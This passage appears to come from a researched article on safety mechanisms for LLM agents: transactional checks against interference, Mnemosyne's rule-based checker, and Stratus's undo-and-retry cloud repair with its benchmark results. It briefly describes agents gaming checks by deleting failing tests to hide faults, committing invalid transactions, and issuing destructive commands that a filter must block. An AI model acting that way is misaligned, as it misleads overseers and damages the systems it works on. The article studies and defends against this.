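The Atomix tests created conflicts on purpose. Khan, whose example of a flight booked for an outdated date appeared earlier, also studied how often such conflicts arise. He describes five kinds:

| Formal name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on information that changed while it was generating text |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that has disappeared since it made its plan |
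| Causal cascade | An agent's work survives after another agent withdraws the result it was based on |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from two copies of the same record |

Khan verified 274 statements with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Some of them establish that his detectors for the first four kinds of interference report exactly the cases their formal definitions cover. The definition for causal cascades is deliberately broad, so that detector catches every real case but also flags some harmless ones. Khan also proved that certain designs prevent each kind of interference, although he verified the split-view result only for an abstract model. The proofs assume that the computer's basic locks work correctly, and they can't show how common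 these problems are.

Khan designed three workloads to range from safe to unsafe, and with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions. In six other workloads based on public templates, it occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace they could all edit, and in none of the other 500. He also found no cases in the 600 existing recordings his software could interpret, out of 1,242 from the collection behind MAST, the taxonomy of team failures. The risk seems to depend mostly on whether agents edit shared records.

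Many detected cases of outdated information also make no difference to the result. Khan gave agents the current information instead to see whether they would decide differently. A reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases and an engineering agent in 18 of 33, but an agent writing its own text did so in none of 100. A system that aborts whenever information is out of date will therefore discard some good work.

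Khan also found problems in software already in use. Four agents sharing a block of memory in Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, lost 18 of 24 additions because they overwrote one another. LangGraph starts all the tool calls from one model response at once, so a fast call can take effect before a slower one that should precede it. In one test with simulated tools, this sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. The transcript still listed the calls in the right order, so a person reading it would have missed the mistake.

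How often actions take effect out of order depends on the model. GPT-4o mini requested several dependent actions at once in all 30 trials, and they took effect out of order in 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one action at a time and never had the problem. Making LangGraph wait for each call to finish before starting the next prevented reordering in all 33 responses that contained several calls. By Khan's informal assessment, Atomix in its strongest configuration prevents stale generation, causal cascades and reordering, but not phantom tools.

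### Checking what the agent wants to do

A transaction can commit in the right order and still be a mistake. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22. It rejected them all once the researchers added a content check before the commit, but someone has to write that check for each application.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, July 2026) describes a system built around such checks, which treats everything a model produces as a proposal. An ordinary program compares each proposal with the current records and a set of written rules, and only that program can commit a change. Calls to outside services wait in an outbox until the program commits the change. In the Thanksgiving example that Chang and Geng also used for SagaLLM, the program would reject a new schedule that no longer included picking up the grandmother.

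One of Mnemosyne's rules prevents an agent from repairing a fault by hiding the evidence, for example by deleting a failing test. In testing, two simpler systems each accepted 20 such repairs, and Mnemosyne accepted none. In another comparison, the workflow system Temporal with conventional checks committed all three invalid plans. Adding Mnemosyne's checker blocked all three and still let a valid plan through. Chang and Geng chose these cases to match their rules, so the results confirm that the checker works as designed but don't show how often it would be needed.

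In a trial with live models, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models proposed 40 repairs to plans already under way, and the checker rejected 16. Checking reduced the system's throughput by 5% to 7%, which is a small loss if even a few of those 16 repairs would have caused damage. But Mnemosyne, like AP2's mandates, can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) adapts four standard database guarantees to agents: atomicity (all of a transaction takes effect or none of it does), consistency (the result obeys the rules), isolation (simultaneous transactions don't interfere) and durability (committed results survive a crash). Because an agent may take a different route each time it does a task, the guarantees apply to what it commits, not to the steps it takes.

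One data-analysis agent explores the data, runs some code and validates the result before moving on. If validation fails, the system discards the changes, removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory and tries again. On 104 data-science tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same Qwen model, but it took 22.8 coding steps per task instead of 9.4. Its lead shrank to about three points with the stronger GLM-5.2.

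Discarding failed attempts seems to matter a lot. On the tasks about the environment, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps stayed in the agent's files and memory. This fits the earlier finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more errors when their record already contains errors. Sun and colleagues' validation relies partly on a small language model's confidence, which is weaker protection than a fixed rule. They also tested their approach only on data files, not on emails, payments or other actions that outsiders can see.

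### The costs of holding back

The most obvious drawback is waiting, which depends on how many agents need the same resource. In the main conflict test, Atomix recorded no waiting, while a lock on the whole workflow delayed each task by 112 milliseconds. The lock caused a 45-millisecond delay even when agents worked on unrelated orders. But Atomix did wait when GPT-4o mini generated text during the combined test, for 635 milliseconds per run compared with 1,651 for the lock.

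One stuck agent can hold up all the agents behind it. In a test where the frontier never advanced, all 200 transactions stayed blocked. Advancing it too early was worse, because all 200 then committed out of order. An orchestrator therefore must abort a stuck transaction after a time limit and make sure the agent can't resume the work later.

Starting over also costs money. Khan found that each aborted attempt costs about as much as one extra generation, so if one attempt in ten aborts, the bill rises by roughly a tenth. Some aborts are unnecessary. For example, if the lamp's description and stock are in the same record and a colleague corrects a typo in the description, the version number changes and Atomix aborts a valid sale.

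Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 types of action on a real database. Checking versions blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, though that figure mainly reflects how many of the changes touched the same record. Checking the condition that mattered, such as whether an approval was still valid, blocked none of these actions and stopped every unsafe action the condition covered. But it missed all five hazards left out of the condition. The lamp's condition, "at least one in stock", is easy to write, but checking versions is probably safer when an agent has read 20 documents before making a decision.

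The software should also track versions itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model supplied, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions because some models gave the wrong number. Atomix avoids this by recording the version when the agent reads the data.

Every tool also needs an adapter. The prototype's 20 adapters average about 17 lines of code each, compared with roughly 50 for a method in which each tool has to support reserve, confirm and cancel operations. Working out everything a tool might change takes longer than writing the code, and somebody has to check the adapter again whenever the tool changes. The prototype runs as a single program on one computer. A company with agents on many machines would need a shared record of frontiers, which Mohammadi and colleagues have only sketched.

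The hardest limit comes from outside services. Atomix can delay the call that sends an email, but it can't make two companies act at the same instant. If a transaction contains a bank transfer and an email, Atomix releases one after the other. If the transfer succeeds but the email fails, Atomix can only retry and then report what happened. But many services can't recognise a retry. In the simulated posting tool that Li used, only one of four social media platforms accepted idempotency keys, which let a service identify repeated requests.

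Mraz and colleagues want outside services to let orchestrators prepare a change, check it and withdraw it before it takes effect. A hotel could, for example, hold a room for ten minutes without charging for it. The travel company could then secure the flight and the hotel before confirming either one. But hotels can't sell a held room to anyone else, so they would probably insist on short limits or charge for the hold. An agent that spends several minutes generating text could easily run out of time.

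## Undo and retry by agents that repair cloud services

Holding an action back helps only if it can be checked before it takes effect. When a cloud service breaks, engineers often can't tell whether a repair will work until they try it on the live system. Stratus, a team of agents that repairs cloud services, therefore makes repairs immediately and undoes the ones that fail. Researchers at the University of Illinois, IBM and Tsinghua University developed the system, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe in *STRATUS*.

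Stratus works on services that run on Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across many computers. A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes manages, usually one running copy of a program. Engineers describe the state they want, such as three pods running a booking program, and Kubernetes makes changes until the real state matches. Many changes are easy to undo because Kubernetes restores the old arrangement once the old description is restored.

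### Four agents and a stack of changes

A detection agent watches for failures. A diagnosis agent then uses logs and records of requests to find the faulty part, and a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair. If the service still fails its health checks, an undo agent reverses the changes and the team tries again, up to nine times. Ordinary code determines which agent runs next. Chen and colleagues rejected debate between agents because repairs are urgent and a fixed order makes safety easier to reason about.

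The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent can change the system, but a filter blocks some destructive commands, such as deleting a whole group of resources. The filter also blocks commands that wait for typed input. Without it, 10.5% of the commands that GPT-4o wrote would have left the agent hanging. Where possible, Kubernetes simulates a command before running it.

Stratus records each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever it changed. The undo agent is a language model that only calls a rollback tool until the stack is empty. The tool reverses the newest change first, the order in which a saga runs its compensations. Stratus is supposed to reject any action it can't undo or replace it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

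### Transactional no-regression

The safety condition, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression, is that a repair attempt may end only in a state no worse than the one it started from. They measure how bad a state *s* is by its severity:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*1*A* + *w*2*V* + *w*3*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a promised response time), and *L* is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights set how much each one counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

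Each attempt is a transaction of at most *K* commands. Stratus records the state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them all. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

| Attempted repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
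| Stop a service, fix it and restart it | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| The same, but with a broken version of the program | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

The severity between attempts never exceeds *b*, its value when the team first detects the fault, however many attempts the team makes. This is because reading changes nothing, a kept attempt never raises the severity, and undoing an attempt restores the state before it. The severity may also never fall, since the rule allows attempts that change nothing.

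The guarantee comes with three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock and the fixed order of the agents ensure this within Stratus.
- Undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly.
- No attempt has more than *K* commands. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20, because allowing more than about 15 steps hardly raised the success rate.

The second assumption is the most demanding, and Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is not yet possible for some changes, such as those involving an application's own data or outside services. The limit on commands is meant to restrict how long the system spends in the middle of a repair, and isn't needed to show that severity never rises between attempts.

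### One fault and two attempts

Chen and colleagues published the log of a repair to a hotel reservation site built for testing. Its databases get disk space through a storage class, which specifies the program Kubernetes should use to supply the disk. The researchers redeployed the site without its storage classes. The databases couldn't start, the services that depended on them kept crashing, and all 117 test requests failed.

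The mitigation agent first identified the connection to Consul, the directory that services use to find one another, as the likely cause. After a health check failed, it found a database that couldn't start because it needed a missing storage class called "geo-storage". The agent created the class but specified a disk provisioner for Amazon's cloud, which the test system didn't have. The database still couldn't start, and the final check of the first attempt found 12 problems.

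Leaving the new class in place would have blocked the correct repair, because Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change the supplier of an existing class. The undo agent called the rollback tool, which deleted the class, and a second call confirmed that nothing else needed undoing.

The second attempt began with a summary of the first, so the agent kept what it had learned despite the system reset. The summary also included the mistaken theory about Consul, and the agent restarted Consul unnecessarily. It then listed the available storage classes, saw that the site's six classes were all missing, and created them with a supplier that the system did have. Several pods were still crashing when it finished. Stratus waited five minutes for them to recover, and the next round of test requests produced no errors.

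Under the no-regression rule alone, Stratus would probably have kept the failed first attempt, because a useless storage class is unlikely to trigger an alert or make a machine unhealthy. Stratus undid the attempt because the site still failed its health checks. In practice, Stratus undoes more than its guarantee requires, and in this case that cleared the way for the correct repair.

### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

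Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on two benchmarks that inject faults into running cloud services. AIOpsLab has 13 repair problems and ITBench has 18. The table shows the share each agent solved:

| Benchmark | Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Stratus | 69.2% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| AIOpsLab | Benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| AIOpsLab | Flash | 38.5% | – | – |
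| AIOpsLab | ReAct | 23.1% | – | – |
| ITBench | Stratus | 50.0% | 19.4% | 28.0% |
| ITBench | Benchmark's own agent | 9.2% | – | 5.7% |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus with GPT-4o solved nine problems and the next best agent solved six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stratus solved 69% of the problems with the model's randomness turned off, but between 33% and 56% at the four other randomness settings. It took about 14 minutes and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 4 minutes and $0.21 for the benchmark's own agent.

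The larger lead on ITBench is less impressive than it looks. In eight of the nine problems that Stratus solved, restarting the affected pods was enough, because the program injecting the fault didn't recognise the new pods. Restarting wouldn't fix a real fault that persists, such as a wrong setting or a failing disk.

To measure what undo and retry contributed, Chen and colleagues removed them from the GPT-4o version:

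| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved one more problem than a single attempt, while adding undo solved six more. Failed repairs seem to leave changes that make the next repair harder, as the wrong storage class would have done. On ITBench, undo didn't help, probably because restarting a pod usually works whatever earlier attempts changed. The evidence for undo therefore comes from 13 problems and one model, though the effect on those problems was large.

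### Newer models and harder faults

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested Stratus with newer models against two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. SREGym has 90 problems, including 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench. In some runs the researchers added noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a pod that crashes and recovers. The table shows how often each agent repaired the fault:

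| Agent and model | 34 older problems | All 90 | All 90 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Stratus, attribute its top score in tests without noise to undo and retry. This is plausible but unproven, because they compared complete agents rather than the same agent with and without undo. One result supports it. Stratus with Sonnet repaired 62% of faults even when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right. It averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one, so retrying seems to make up for some wrong diagnoses.

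Noise removed much of this advantage. Stratus often reached its 30-minute limit, and its average number of attempts after a wrong diagnosis fell to 1.6. All the agents tended to settle on the first plausible fault, even when they later found evidence of the real one. Undo resets the system but doesn't correct an agent's mistaken diagnosis, as the needless restart of Consul showed.

Claude Code did about as well as Stratus without noise and much better with noise, so a strong model may not need Stratus's undo procedure to repair most faults. But these scores count only successful repairs, not the damage each agent did when it failed, which no-regression is meant to limit.

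Newer models can't yet do this kind of work reliably. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites an IBM Research report in which frontier models score below 50% on ITBench-AA, a 2026 benchmark of business IT tasks.

### What the guarantee leaves out

No-regression limits the severity between attempts but not during them, when customers are still using the service. In the example with the broken program, the severity doubled from 15 to 30 before Stratus undid the repair. Suppose the travel company's site gets 1,000 requests a minute, and a failed attempt raises the share that fail from 15% to 30% for five minutes. That attempt causes 750 extra failures, and ten such attempts cause 7,500 without breaking the guarantee. The limit of 20 commands doesn't prevent this, because a single command can take a service offline for several minutes.

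Undoing a repair, like restoring a snapshot, can discard data that customers have entered in the meantime. For example, if the agent has switched the travel site to a new database, restoring the old settings reconnects the site to the old database, which lacks any bookings made since the switch. If undo also deletes the new database, those bookings are lost. Even a restart can do lasting damage. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the example of a restart that corrupts work a service was processing.

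Some failures continue after their cause is gone. In one SREGym problem, services give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded. If a failed repair caused such an overload, restoring the old settings might not end it, because undoing the repair doesn't remove the requests already piling up.

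The severity measure can also miss serious harm because it is a weighted sum, so an improvement of one kind can offset damage of another. If every weight is 1, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks two service guarantees lowers the severity by one, so Stratus could keep it. Sending test requests helps catch failures that other checks miss. In one AIOpsLab problem, every pod looked healthy while 115 of 117 requests failed, and Stratus kept working until no requests failed.

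However, successful requests don't prove that the data is intact. According to the log of the hotel site's repair, Kubernetes created new volumes for the databases, presumably empty at first, instead of reconnecting the old ones. That was enough for the benchmark, but a real hotel would also need its existing reservations back.

The lock applies only to Stratus's own agents, so an engineer or an automatic scaling program can change the same service during a repair attempt. If an engineer fixes the fault, Stratus may keep a harmful change of its own because the overall severity fell. If a rush of customers raises the severity, Stratus may undo a good repair. Undo could also erase the engineer's work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not handle simultaneous changes from outside Stratus.

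### Testing repairs before they reach customers

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that first tries each repair on a copy of the service, so that failures that show up there do not affect customers. It also estimates how far any damage could spread, and lets a repair proceed only if its confidence that the repair can be undone passes a threshold the operator sets. A copy may behave differently from a live system with real traffic, so it would be sensible to keep an undo procedure as well.

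*Safe Remediation* argues that the main difficulty is deciding whether to act. Its system decides whether to ask a person based on how confident the diagnosis agent is, how important the service is and how busy the on-call engineers are. This could prevent repairs that undo can't reverse, but it depends on the agent reporting low confidence when it might be wrong. The agents in SREGym were often poor at considering other explanations.

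*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies undo and retry to long agent tasks in general. The agent can request a rollback partway through a task by giving a reason, whereas in Stratus an attempt must finish and fail the health checks first. The agent then returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The request tool can't change anything, so a bad request can't directly damage the system.

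### Use on live systems

Most published systems still leave repairs to people. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only advised engineers, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had been compared with an alternative in a controlled trial on a live service.

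IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* reports that IBM's engineers have begun testing Project ALICE, a team of agents that looks for the bug behind a failure and writes a report. ALICE leaves the repair to the engineers, though the article also mentions an "undo button" that IBM recently built for agents of this kind.

*Diviner* (2026) reports on a diagnosis agent used on large-scale infrastructure. Across several thousand incidents, the median time to fix an incident was about a third as long when engineers used the agent as when they didn't. Engineers may have used it on different kinds of incidents, so the agent may not account for the whole difference.

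Agents have more freedom in some cloud networks. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) describes an agent that resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human help and cut their average repair time from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. It handled 12 types of incident at first and expanded to 47 over six months. Its actions caused no incidents in the two most serious categories. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports success rates above 90% for well-understood faults in a network serving millions of customers. Fewer than 5% of the repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers.

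These results are strong evidence that agents can safely make some repairs to live systems, but both networks restricted the agents to certain types of incident. The comparisons with human repair times are weaker evidence than a controlled trial would be, because the incidents that agents can handle alone are probably easier than average. Stratus has a harder task, since it must try repairs for faults that nobody has described in advance. Its published tests all ran on systems without real customers.
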